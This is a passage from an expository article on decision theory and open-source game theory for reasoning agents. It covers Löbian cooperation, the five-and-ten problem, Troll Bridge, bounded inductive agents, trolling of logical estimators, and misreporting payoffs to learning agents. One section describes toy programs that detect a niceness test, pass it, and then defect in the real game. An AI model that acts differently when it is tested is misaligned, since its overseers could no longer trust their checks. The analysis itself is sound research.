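Full cooperation is the only fixed point, as with NicerBot. But the rule's weakness is that the agent also cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because c is 0 and the statement is again automatically true. Demski's logic has the same weakness once we add that contradictions have probability 0, because it then proves that x has probability 0 and hence that □ₚx → x. The original version with proofs is safe because, when x is false, proving "if x is provable, then x" would require proving that x has no proof, and Peano Arithmetic can't do this for any statement without proving its own consistency. We could protect the probabilistic agent by also requiring a high estimate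 that the opponent cooperates, but then two copies that expect defection would defect, making mutual defection a fixed point again.

In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski still regards Payor's lemma as the better candidate for reasoning under uncertainty. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail because of small differences between the players' proof systems, even if both players consider both systems almost certainly sound. However, the rule for groups is written for a game in which everyone already knows what "cooperate" means, and he hasn't found a way to turn it into a general procedure for making decisions with probabilities. The reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, also treats it as uncertain whether the probabilistic version will work.

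### Fair agents that refer to fair agents

A reflective oracle can handle two players whose actions depend on estimates of each other. LaVictoire's definition of a fair agent contains another circularity, because any additional agents that a fair agent introduces must also be fair. If C₁ introduces C₂ and C₂ introduces C₁, checking whether they are fair never ends.

If we accepted such pairs whenever neither member breaks a rule directly, we would readmit BlueEyedBot. Suppose C₁ cooperates with an opponent Z with probability equal to the estimated probability that C₂ would cooperate with Z, and C₂ does the same with C₁. This is the copying rule again, so for each Z, every shared value from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. An oracle can select 1 for every blue Z and 0 for every brown one. Both agents then discriminate by colour, even though neither program mentions it and every estimate is accurate.

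LaVictoire's proposed ranks would exclude such pairs, because C₁ and C₂ would each have to rank below the other. An agent's rank is the largest number of environments it can consider in one decision, so DefectBot has rank 0, and an agent that only estimates how Z will play against it has rank 1. The probabilistic version of PrudentBot considers both its own game with Z and Z's game with DefectBot, so it has rank 2 and may introduce DefectBot, which ranks lower.

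LaVictoire feared that ranks would exclude interesting agents. A mild example is an agent designed to estimate how Z would treat PrudentBot. It considers two games, so it has rank 2, the same as PrudentBot, and therefore may not introduce PrudentBot. Adding a pointless third question would raise its rank and avoid the problem, which suggests that counting environments is a poor measure of complexity. Other exclusions are harder to avoid. An agent can't estimate how it would play against a copy of itself, because the copy would be an additional agent of the same rank. An agent that checks one more game for every line of Z's code considers finitely many games each time, but the number has no upper limit, so the agent has no rank. A reflective oracle could answer both agents' questions.

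Ranks also don't remove the circularity between the original players. A and Z are both part of the problem, so neither has to rank below the other, and each may base its action on an estimate of the other's. The copying rule, the threshold rule and NicerBot all have rank 1, and two copies of each still have the fixed points in the table above.

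## Why are accurate predictions not enough for choosing well?

An agent with a reflective oracle can find out how likely its opponent is to cooperate. To maximize expected utility, it also needs to know what it would get from each of its own actions. It will take only one of them, so nothing that happens afterwards shows whether its estimates for the other actions were right.

### The five and the ten

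Suppose an agent that wants only money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent may fail to take the ten if it can predict its own behavior, even though the choice looks easy. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about.

The usual way to value an action is by conditional probability. For example, the probability of getting nothing, given that the agent takes the ten, is

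P(gets 0 | takes 10) = P(takes 10 and gets 0) / P(takes 10).

If the estimator is certain that the agent takes the five, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that this always happens with a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent, because every action except one has probability zero.

The estimator could fill the gap with any number it likes. Suppose it makes these three estimates.

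| Estimate | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent takes the five | 1 | It takes the five |
| Payoff if it takes the five | 5 | It gets 5 |
| Payoff if it takes the ten | 0 | The case never arises |

The agent estimates that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0, so it takes the five, and every estimate about something that happens is exactly right. Coherence doesn't rule out the 0 either. A bet against that estimate would apply only if the agent took the ten. Since the agent takes the five, the bet is called off and both sides take back their stakes, however absurd the estimate was.

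The LessWrong post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an agent that uses proofs instead. It searches proofs up to some length for statements of the form "if the agent takes action A, its payoff is U", and takes the action with the highest U it finds. A proof that it will take the five can't lead this agent to reject the ten. If it had such a proof, it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars", because a false condition implies anything. It would then take the ten.

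A commenter on the post considered replacing the proofs with probabilities, and gave an example showing that penalizing an estimator for any probability it gives to false statements doesn't ensure good choices. Action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An "evil" estimator gives 99% to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes both statements true, the first because its condition is false. The estimator incurs no penalty, but the agent gets 995 less than it would have gotten from action 1.

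Proofs can also mislead an agent that uses a slightly different rule. In a version of Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent takes the five if it finds a proof of φ, the statement "taking the five pays 5, and taking the ten pays 0". Otherwise it takes the ten.

1. Suppose φ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of φ is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
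3. Hence φ is true if it is provable, and the axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, φ is provable.

Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five. If it instead looked for short proofs first and acted on the first comparison it proved, it would take the ten in this simple case, since a very short proof shows that the ten pays 10. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the world is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shorter one.

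A little uncertainty about the agent's own action ensures that the conditional probabilities are defined, but not that they are useful. Suppose the agent takes the ten only if a cosmic ray damages its hardware, which has a probability of 0.001, and a damaged agent loses the bill nine times out of ten. Its expected payoff, given that it takes the ten, is 0.1 × 10 = 1. This estimate is accurate, but because 1 is less than 5, the agent takes the five. Soares and Fallenstein describe the problem as a spurious correlation, because the estimate reflects what might cause the agent to take the ten rather than the effects of taking it, which the agent needs to know.

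### The mathematical intuition module

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, from 2009, makes the dependence on an estimator explicit. His decision algorithm S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. It has a list of programs P₁, P₂, … that it cares about, which may include one that describes the physical universe. A utility function U scores the ways these programs could run, E₁, E₂, and so on. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition" supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the ways they could run. S then returns the Y with the largest value of

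Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …).

This idea later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai assumes that the module gives a forecast for every output, including those S won't return, and that its forecasts reflect logical connections. If some program contains a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, the module's forecast for that program must change whenever Y changes. Dai doesn't explain how the module would do this. He calls logical uncertainty an open problem and treats the use of expected utility as a placeholder.

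His counterfactual mugging example shows how much depends on the module. An agent with 100 dollars faces a coin toss. On heads, the predictor Omega asks for the 100 dollars. On tails, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Let a be the module's probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent's policy is to pay, and b the same probability if the agent's policy is to refuse.

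- Paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a.
- Refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b.

The agent pays if a exceeds b by more than 0.01. But it follows only one policy, so only one of the two numbers can ever be tested. If the module sets a and b equal, the agent refuses and never learns how Omega would have treated an agent that pays. In the comments on the 2010 post, someone who had discussed the module with Dai concluded that the idea couldn't work, because proving that it works would take too many assumptions about good behaviour that real mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy.

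Logical inductors do not by themselves supply what Dai was missing. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out that maximizing expected utility with an inductor's probabilities fails, and the five-and-ten problem shows why. Suppose an agent faces the choice every day and decides using the market's conditional expectations. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth and places conditional bets that hold the value of taking the five at 5 and the value of taking the ten at 0. The agent therefore takes the five every day, so the bets on the five are accurate and the bets on the ten are called off. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets the next day, so the market can satisfy the logical induction criterion while the agent takes the five forever.

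In this example, one could require the market to be consistent with the easy proof that taking the ten pays 10. That requirement doesn't help when the agent can learn an action's payoff only by taking it.

### Exploration and its side effects

The trader's bets would lose if the agent sometimes took the ten. Exploration ensures that it does by making the agent take every action with at least some small probability ε, for example by having it take any action whose estimated probability falls below ε. With ε at 0.01, the agent takes the ten on about 1% of days and gets 10 each time. Anyone betting on a payoff of 0 loses, the estimate rises, and the agent switches to the ten.

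It then has to keep taking the five on 1% of days, so it averages 9.95 instead of 10. That loss is small here, but an agent that makes many decisions will eventually explore an action that does serious harm. The agent also must not know in advance when it is about to explore. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, it could treat those days as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days.

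A more basic problem is that exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing it. The experiment then makes stealing look profitable, even though a regular policy of stealing would keep the agent from getting the job.

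We can quantify this by adding a bonus to the five-and-ten problem. In addition to the bill it takes, the agent gets 100 dollars times the probability that its estimator assigned to it taking the five-dollar bill.

| | Agent takes the ten 99% of the time | Agent takes the five 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff when it takes the ten** | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| **Payoff when it takes the five** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 99 = 104 |

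Whatever its habit, the agent finds that taking the ten earns 5 more than taking the five. It therefore learns to take the ten and gets about 11, although a habit of taking the five would have earned it about 104. Its estimates are all accurate and based on plenty of experience, but they hold the estimator's forecast fixed, and that forecast depends on the agent's policy.

The same thing destroys cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent cooperates 99% of the time, and the opponent cooperates with whatever probability it predicts the agent will. When the agent cooperates, it expects 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. When it explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't foresee it, so the agent expects 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92. The agent therefore learns to defect. Once the opponent has learned to predict this, defecting is worth only 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08, but cooperating is worth just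 0.05, so the agent has no reason to cooperate again.

### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an estimator that respects every proof makes an agent refuse a good option. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up if unsound logic leads the agent to cross. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a purely mathematical version. Crossing has utility 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and staying has utility 5. Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should cross.

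Suppose the agent's estimator P gives probability 1 to every statement Peano Arithmetic proves, 0 to every statement it refutes, and a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to all others. The agent follows two rules.

- If P gives probability 0 to its crossing, it crosses. This odd rule stops P from ruling out crossing, so that conditional probabilities given crossing are defined.
- Otherwise, it crosses only if its expected payoff, given that it crosses, is above 5.

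Let φ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose φ is provable. P then gives it probability 1, so the expected payoff given crossing is 0, unless crossing has probability 0.
2. Since 0 is less than 5, the agent can cross only by the first rule. That requires a proof that it stays.
3. If there is such a proof, Peano Arithmetic can verify that the proof exists, work out that P gives crossing a probability of 0, and conclude that the agent crosses. It then proves both that the agent stays and that it crosses, so it is inconsistent and crossing pays 0.
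4. So if φ is provable, φ is true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.
5. P therefore gives φ probability 1. The agent values crossing at 0 and stays.

Caution about a small risk doesn't explain why the agent refuses to cross. If it assigned a one-in-a-million probability to arithmetic being inconsistent and weighted the payoffs accordingly, crossing would be worth 9.99999. It would also refuse if it got 4.99 instead of 0 from a collapse, because the argument works whenever a collapse is worse than staying. φ is true, since the agent doesn't cross, but the *Counterexample* post argues that we should still trust our intuition that getting 0 is not a real consequence of crossing.

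The argument assumes that the estimator's forecast for an action must agree with anything the agent can prove about that action. Demski's 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* rejects this assumption. He proposes that estimates of what would follow from an action are subjective, like probabilities, and need to satisfy only a few coherence constraints to be rational. On this view, an agent can have a proof of φ and still expect 10 from crossing, so step 2 of the argument fails.

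This solution requires estimates that aren't ordinary conditional probabilities. If P gives φ probability 1 and crossing any positive probability, the ordinary formula sets the probability of getting 0 given crossing at exactly 1. Something else therefore has to constrain the estimates. Otherwise, an author could write any rule of conduct into the estimates for untaken actions, and even proofs would not count against those estimates.

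Exploration would occasionally lead this agent to cross and learn that crossing yields 10. But we can change the problem so that the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross. The bridge then collapses every time the agent crosses to explore, which reinforces its mistake.

### Testing hypotheses that promise more

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid estimates for untaken actions. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with finitely many options and rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get from it. The theory does not define the reward another option would have given.

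The agent compares itself with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent", or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

**No overestimation.** The average of its estimates minus its rewards must not stay above zero in the long run.

**Coverage** requires the agent to have grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must test the hypothesis by taking its recommended option in some rounds, and the total of the rewards minus the promises in those rounds must fall without limit.

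Neither condition alone ensures good choices. An agent could meet the first by always taking a bad option and estimating its reward correctly. In the five-and-ten problem, let the five give a reward of 0.5 and the ten a reward of 1, and suppose the agent always takes the five and estimates 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1 exceeds the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. In each test, the agent receives exactly the promised reward. The total difference between received and promised rewards therefore stays at 0, so the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent must estimate 1. Since it may not overestimate, it must then earn 1 on average, which requires taking the ten in nearly every round.

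By the same reasoning, if an option's reward is always at least some amount that a hypothesis can compute quickly, a BRIA's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. This result also implies that a BRIA crosses the bridge in the *Counterexample* version of Troll Bridge, provided arithmetic is consistent. Whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends crossing, the agent receives the promised reward, and a proof of φ gives the agent no reason to reject the hypothesis.

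BRIAs can also handle problems designed to defeat a predictor. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option a₀ pays 1/2, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 if it chooses a₁. An agent that knew the value of both options would always want the one it wasn't going to choose, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take a₀, because a₁ pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. It also learns to value a bet on a remote binary digit of π at 1/2 if it can't predict such digits better than chance.

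Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a BRIA with an auction.

1. In round t, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(t × i²), which it adds to its wealth.
2. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
3. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

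A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and earns 0.2 loses 0.7, so it soon can't afford to win. But its total allowance grows without limit, so it always gets another chance. The allowance paid out per round shrinks toward zero, which prevents the agent from overestimating in the long run.

The tests resemble exploration, but the theory doesn't require the agent to randomize. Minimizing regret, a common standard in learning theory, does lead to randomizing. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned from the best option. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent chooses a₁ with probability p, a₁ pays 1/4 + p/2, and a₂ pays p/4 more. Always choosing a₁ earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always choosing a₂ earns 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimizes regret would therefore earn only a third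 of what it could.

### Two such agents in a game

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two BRIAs play the same game repeatedly, they can converge to play arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting guarantees a reward of at least 2 and mutual cooperation gives each player 5, BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate. Fear of later punishment can't explain this cooperation, because each BRIA aims only for reward in the current round.

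To see how the proof works, suppose both players cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate a reward of 4, which is less than they earn on average. They test hypotheses only in the remaining rounds, taking turns, and while one player tests, the other chooses whatever is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 10 gets 2 in each test, because the opponent defects too. It falls 8 short every time, so the player may reject it.

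The coverage condition therefore lets an agent choose which rounds count as tests. Both players meet the criterion because they test hypotheses only in rounds when the opponent defects. Even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 5 fails in those rounds.

The theorem also covers the earlier unequal bargain, since its payoffs of 7 and 3 are both above 2. The designers of two BRIAs could therefore still assign the bargain's roles by colour.

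The criterion also constrains only the long run, as logical induction does. Its guarantees concern the reward an option gives when the agent takes it, not what a policy would earn. In the five-and-ten problem with the bonus, taking the ten always gives at least 10 and taking the five at least 5. The theorem therefore guarantees the agent an average of only 10, far below the 104 it could earn by being predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also make the agent's beliefs coherent in the way a logical inductor's are.

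A BRIA also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, although the auction can keep the difference small. If the agent could run within the hypotheses' time limit, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it could never test that hypothesis.

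## How can other players manipulate an estimator?

Even an estimator that is built in good faith and given no false information can mislead its agent if another player controls something the estimator relies on. That player may be a kind of program the estimator doesn't account for. It may also choose which evidence the estimator receives, behave differently during a test, or shape the record from which the estimator learns.

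### An opponent missing from the prior

UncertainBot chooses its action based on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to different kinds of opponent before it has any evidence. When its opponent may be either PrudentBot or DefectBot, UncertainBot cooperates if it assigns PrudentBot a probability above 2/5.

The LessWrong post that introduced UncertainBot also describes TraitorBot, which reads UncertainBot's beliefs and defects if it predicts that UncertainBot will still cooperate. Suppose UncertainBot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its opponent being PrudentBot and 0.4 to its being DefectBot, and therefore cooperates. TraitorBot reads these probabilities, defects and gets 10, while UncertainBot gets 0.

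In the post's version, TraitorBot cooperates when the probability is below 2/5. This is a mistake against UncertainBot, which defects in that case, so TraitorBot gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by defecting. Cooperating makes sense only against opponents that respond to TraitorBot's choice, such as PrudentBot.

The attack works because UncertainBot's prior gives TraitorBot a probability of zero. UncertainBot could defend itself by giving traitors a positive probability, but this can also stop it from cooperating with PrudentBot. Suppose it starts with 0.75 for PrudentBot and 0.25 for CooperateBot, then moves a share t of its prior to traitors that always defect against it. Its expected payoff is now 5(1 − t) from cooperating and 4(1 − t) + 2t from defecting. UncertainBot keeps cooperating, and losing to traitors, until t reaches 1/3. Above 1/3 it defects, which protects it from traitors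 but gets it 2 instead of 5 against PrudentBot.

According to the post, a prior that lists programs by name could also give two identical traitors different probabilities. Traitors can anticipate that an opponent is looking for them, and the post leaves open how to represent these levels of deception. Outside such games, a player may know exactly what another player will do without knowing whether it counts as cooperation.

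A better defence is to examine the opponent itself. TraitorBot can't exploit PrudentBot, because PrudentBot needs a proof that TraitorBot in particular will cooperate. But if an estimator relies on evidence about its opponent, the opponent may be able to choose that evidence.

### True theorems in a misleading order

A Bayesian reasoner that learns a theorem rules out every possibility that conflicts with it and rescales the remaining probabilities. Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which theorems to prove to such a reasoner can push its estimates up or down almost at will using only valid proofs, which he called trolling.

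The simplest version of the result is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. It applies to any computable estimator P that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and never gives a theorem probability 0. Let x be a statement whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, such as "Z cooperates with A".

1. There is a theorem t that P considers at most 50% likely if x is true. Otherwise, given x, P would put every theorem above 1/2 and every refutable statement below 1/2. No algorithm can separate the two in this way.
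2. Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is a theorem too. The troll presents a proof of it.
3. P rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of x's probability. It rules out no cases in which x is false, so the odds of x fall by at least half.

If P initially assigns x a probability of 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. Ten such proofs reduce them to at most 4 to 1,024, a probability below 0.4%. To raise the odds instead, the troll finds a refutable statement c that P considers likely if x is false, and proves "c implies x". For some statements that the axioms never settle, the troll can alternate between the two methods forever, so P's estimate keeps moving back and forth between values near 0 and values near 1.

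Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, which states that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, so the paradox may make someone doubt the axiom. A troll, however, keeps looking for consequences that raise such doubts.

A troll can also mislead P about statements that have a proof or refutation nobody has found yet. Suppose Z will defect, but only after a long calculation. Before a one-shot game, Z's author could show A enough true theorems to raise A's probability that Z cooperates to 0.99. A would eventually discover the mistake, but only after the game.

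Demski had earlier proposed updating on "t is provable" instead of t, so that a reasoner would respond to a new proof in a way that its past self would endorse. He proved that this reasoner is trollable too, under slightly different conditions. Someone suggested to him that the real problem was that the reasoner ignored where the evidence came from. For example, if a person shows us coloured balls from a pit, our inferences about the rest should depend on how that person picks them. A reasoner that expected a troll to present evidence against x might not need to change its estimate when the evidence arrived.

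*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that this defence fails too. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement x, and a troll proves "x implies yₙ" for every theorem y₁, y₂, … in a predictable order. Roughly, each proof multiplies the odds of x by the probability that P assigned to the next theorem, assuming x. If the product of these factors had a positive limit, P would assign positive probability to a complete, consistent theory containing all of arithmetic. No computable P can do this, so the product must tend to zero even if P predicts the troll well.

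The troll has no effect if the agent proves the theorems first, as long as the agent doesn't change its search order to stay ahead of the troll. Demski worried more about the search order itself, because an agent's own theorem prover could happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

### A prior that limits the swings

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the worst of this. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how it works.

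1. Choose a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.
2. Imagine that nature announces true sentences one at a time. It draws each from μ and skips any that contradict earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
3. When someone proves a sentence, update on the fact that nature announced this sentence next, not just on the fact that it is true.

Nature could always announce x next, so the probability of x can't fall below μ(x) unless earlier announcements rule x out, and it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x) unless earlier announcements imply x. If μ gives 0.01 to both x and its negation, a troll can only move the estimate between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimates also converge, to limits that depend on which sentences people eventually prove but not on the order of the proofs.

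However, commenters on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that a troll can still cause large swings within these bounds. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. For all other sentences, the bounds are wider than 0.01 to 0.99. An opponent can exploit this by padding its program, because "Z cooperates with A" is a different sentence for each padded version of Z, and μ must give almost all of these sentences tiny probabilities. With enough padding, the bounds offer practically no protection.

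The prior also never adjusts for the fact that someone is selecting the evidence. It models the next theorem as a random draw from μ, however one-sided the theorems have been so far. And because it enforces only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", it can give positive probability to combinations of statements that a longer proof would show to be impossible.

The illustrated post still describes logical induction as the best treatment of logical uncertainty. A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems come in, although it isn't exactly Bayesian. But convergence doesn't stop other players from manipulating the estimate on the day an agent has to play.

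### Selected arguments

Heuristic estimators accept arguments that fall short of proof, which gives an opponent more arguments to choose from. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains why even an ideal estimator's estimate wouldn't always get closer to the truth when it is given a valid argument.

Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1. With no arguments, a sensible estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate in the wrong direction. This can happen by chance, and Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

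An opponent in a game could mislead an estimator by choosing which arguments to give it. Suppose Z cooperates if at least 51 of a certain 101 digits of π are odd, and only 40 of them are. Z's author gives the estimator 40 arguments, each computing one of the odd digits. The estimator treats the other 61 digits as coin tosses. Since Z needs only 11 more odd digits, the estimator puts the probability of cooperation very close to 1, even though the other 61 digits are all even and Z defects.

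A computation of all 101 digits would correct the estimate, because a heuristic estimator must respect proofs, but the agent or someone on its side would have to supply it. Christiano and colleagues hope for a more general protection, where a good informal argument has a formal version that keeps the estimate near the right value, whatever misleading arguments come with it. They don't know of an estimator that achieves this. Someone could meet the requirement for any finite list of test questions by writing the answers into the estimator, so Christiano and colleagues propose keeping some of the questions private.

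Another approach is to judge the quality of the arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for each computation it presents. Short arguments that explain a result score better than exhaustive calculations, so the 40 separate digits would score badly. This would help people find good arguments to give an estimator, but cherry-picked arguments could still skew its estimates.

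### Programs that recognize a test

An agent can rely less on evidence from others by running the opponent's program itself. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot does this, and its chain of simulations ends if it faces only one opponent. With two opponents and ε = 0.1, each call leads to 1.8 more on average, so the number of calls keeps growing.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post from August 2026, tries to avoid these nested simulations. It calls a program "nice" if the program doesn't try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. An agent could then cooperate with nice programs and defect against all others. Such an agent would be nice itself, so the hope was that a population of these agents would cooperate with one another.

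The first attempt, NiceProbeSimulator, runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. εGroundedFairBot passes this test. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and fails, so NiceProbeSimulator would defect against a program that FairBot can cooperate with.

A program called AntiNiceProbeSimulator passes the test and then defects in the real game. It runs its opponent without giving it another player's program. CooperateBot ignores the other player's program, so it still returns "cooperate", and AntiNiceProbeSimulator copies this answer. NiceProbeSimulator crashes when it tries to run the missing program, and AntiNiceProbeSimulator then defects. The post concludes that an opponent can always detect when it is being tested against a program that ignores its opponent, because it has access to the program it is facing.

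The second attempt, NiceProbeInspector, edits the opponent's code instead of running it. It replaces every call to NiceProbeInspector with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. εGroundedFairBot passes this check because it defects only if its simulation returns "defect".

AntiNiceProbeInspector defeats this version. Like TrollBot, it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, but it determines this by simulation. The edit changes the result of this simulation to "cooperate", so the edited program always cooperates and passes the check. In the real game, NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot, so AntiNiceProbeInspector defects against NiceProbeInspector.

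The post proposes replacing a call only if the call is about how NiceProbeInspector would play against the opponent itself. The rules would also have to forbid programs from copying or renaming their opponent, since a new name could hide the call. Even if this worked, two problems would remain.

- **NiceProbeInspector fails to cooperate with a copy of itself.** Neither copy simulates its opponent, so there is no call to replace. The check can't reach a conclusion, and both copies defect. The rule could treat inspections like simulations and replace their results too. But then a program could rewrite its opponent's code to "always defect", inspect that and still pass.
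- **A nice program can run out of time.** BudgetBot simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, but defects if the simulation hasn't finished. The edit removes the slow simulation, so NiceProbeInspector correctly judges BudgetBot to be nice and cooperates. In the real game, simulating NiceProbeInspector may take more than a second. BudgetBot then defects and gets 10, while NiceProbeInspector gets 0.

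BudgetBot can time out against εGroundedFairBot in the same way. One commenter suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps to divide among its simulations. This would prevent endless chains, but a program could still run out of steps before reaching an answer.

The best protection against programs that recognize a test is to make the test the same as the game. εGroundedFairBot does this by running the opponent against εGroundedFairBot itself, which requires nested simulations. Another option is to use proofs about the real game. Payor's fair player, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it, is close to a proof-based version of niceness, and two such players cooperate with each other. A proof about BudgetBot's real behaviour would have to take its time limit into account, so a player using that proof wouldn't mistake BudgetBot for a program that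 always cooperates. The post leaves open whether any property that can be tested without simulation excludes both exploitation and failures of recognition.

### Misreporting payoffs to a learning agent

In a repeated game, an agent can learn from its opponent's past actions without reading any code. Many learning agents aim for low regret, which means that in the long run they earn about as much per round as they would have by always playing the best single action. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who use such agents to play for them. Each user tells their agent what each outcome is worth, and the agents then play many rounds against each other. The paper shows that users can often gain by misreporting their payoffs to their own agents.

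One of their examples is a variant of matching pennies. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 2/3 and the column player chooses Left with probability 2/5. Their expected payoffs are 1/5 and 1/3, respectively. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated 50,000 rounds between two learning agents with honest users. The agents' strategies kept changing, but the row agent played Top 66.5% of the time and the column agent played Left 40.5% of the time, close to the equilibrium probabilities.

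Now suppose the row user reports that Top and Left is worth 1 instead of 2.

1. The column agent's payoffs haven't changed. At equilibrium, the row agent still plays Top with probability 2/3, which makes Left and Right equally good for the column agent.
2. Let c be the payoff that the row user reports and q the probability of Left. The row agent must also be indifferent between its actions, so cq − (1 − q) = −q + (1 − q), which gives q = 2/(c + 3). Lowering c from 2 to 1 raises q from 2/5 to 1/2.
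3. The row user's true expected payoff is (4q − 1)/3. It rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

By the same formulas, reporting 0 would give the row user a payoff of 5/9, and reporting a value close to −1 would give a payoff close to 1. The column user loses nothing, because Left and Right both give the column agent 1/3 when the row agent plays Top two thirds of the time.

In other games, misreporting does hurt the opponent. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both report honestly, each firm's agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more and the other firm's agent responds by producing less. The first firm then earns 1/32 and the other only 1/64. If both firms misreport, in equilibrium each reports a cost of 2/5 and earns 1/50, less than the 1/36 each earns when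 both are honest.

This manipulation doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An honest user's agent learns to defect whatever the other agent does, so the other user can't do better than letting their own agent defect too.

If one user misreports, the other can misreport too. In the equilibrium of the matching-pennies variant, the row user reports 3 instead of 2 and the column user reports 1/3 instead of 3. Their true payoffs are then 1/5 and 1/3, the same as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in all two-action games where the players' interests are opposed in this way.

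The designer of a game may also be able to choose rules that make honest reporting the best strategy. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best to bid what the item is worth to them. In another paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that this doesn't hold when learning agents bid for people. The agents' users have reasons to misreport their values in second-price auctions but prefer to be honest in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids.

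### Playing against a learner directly

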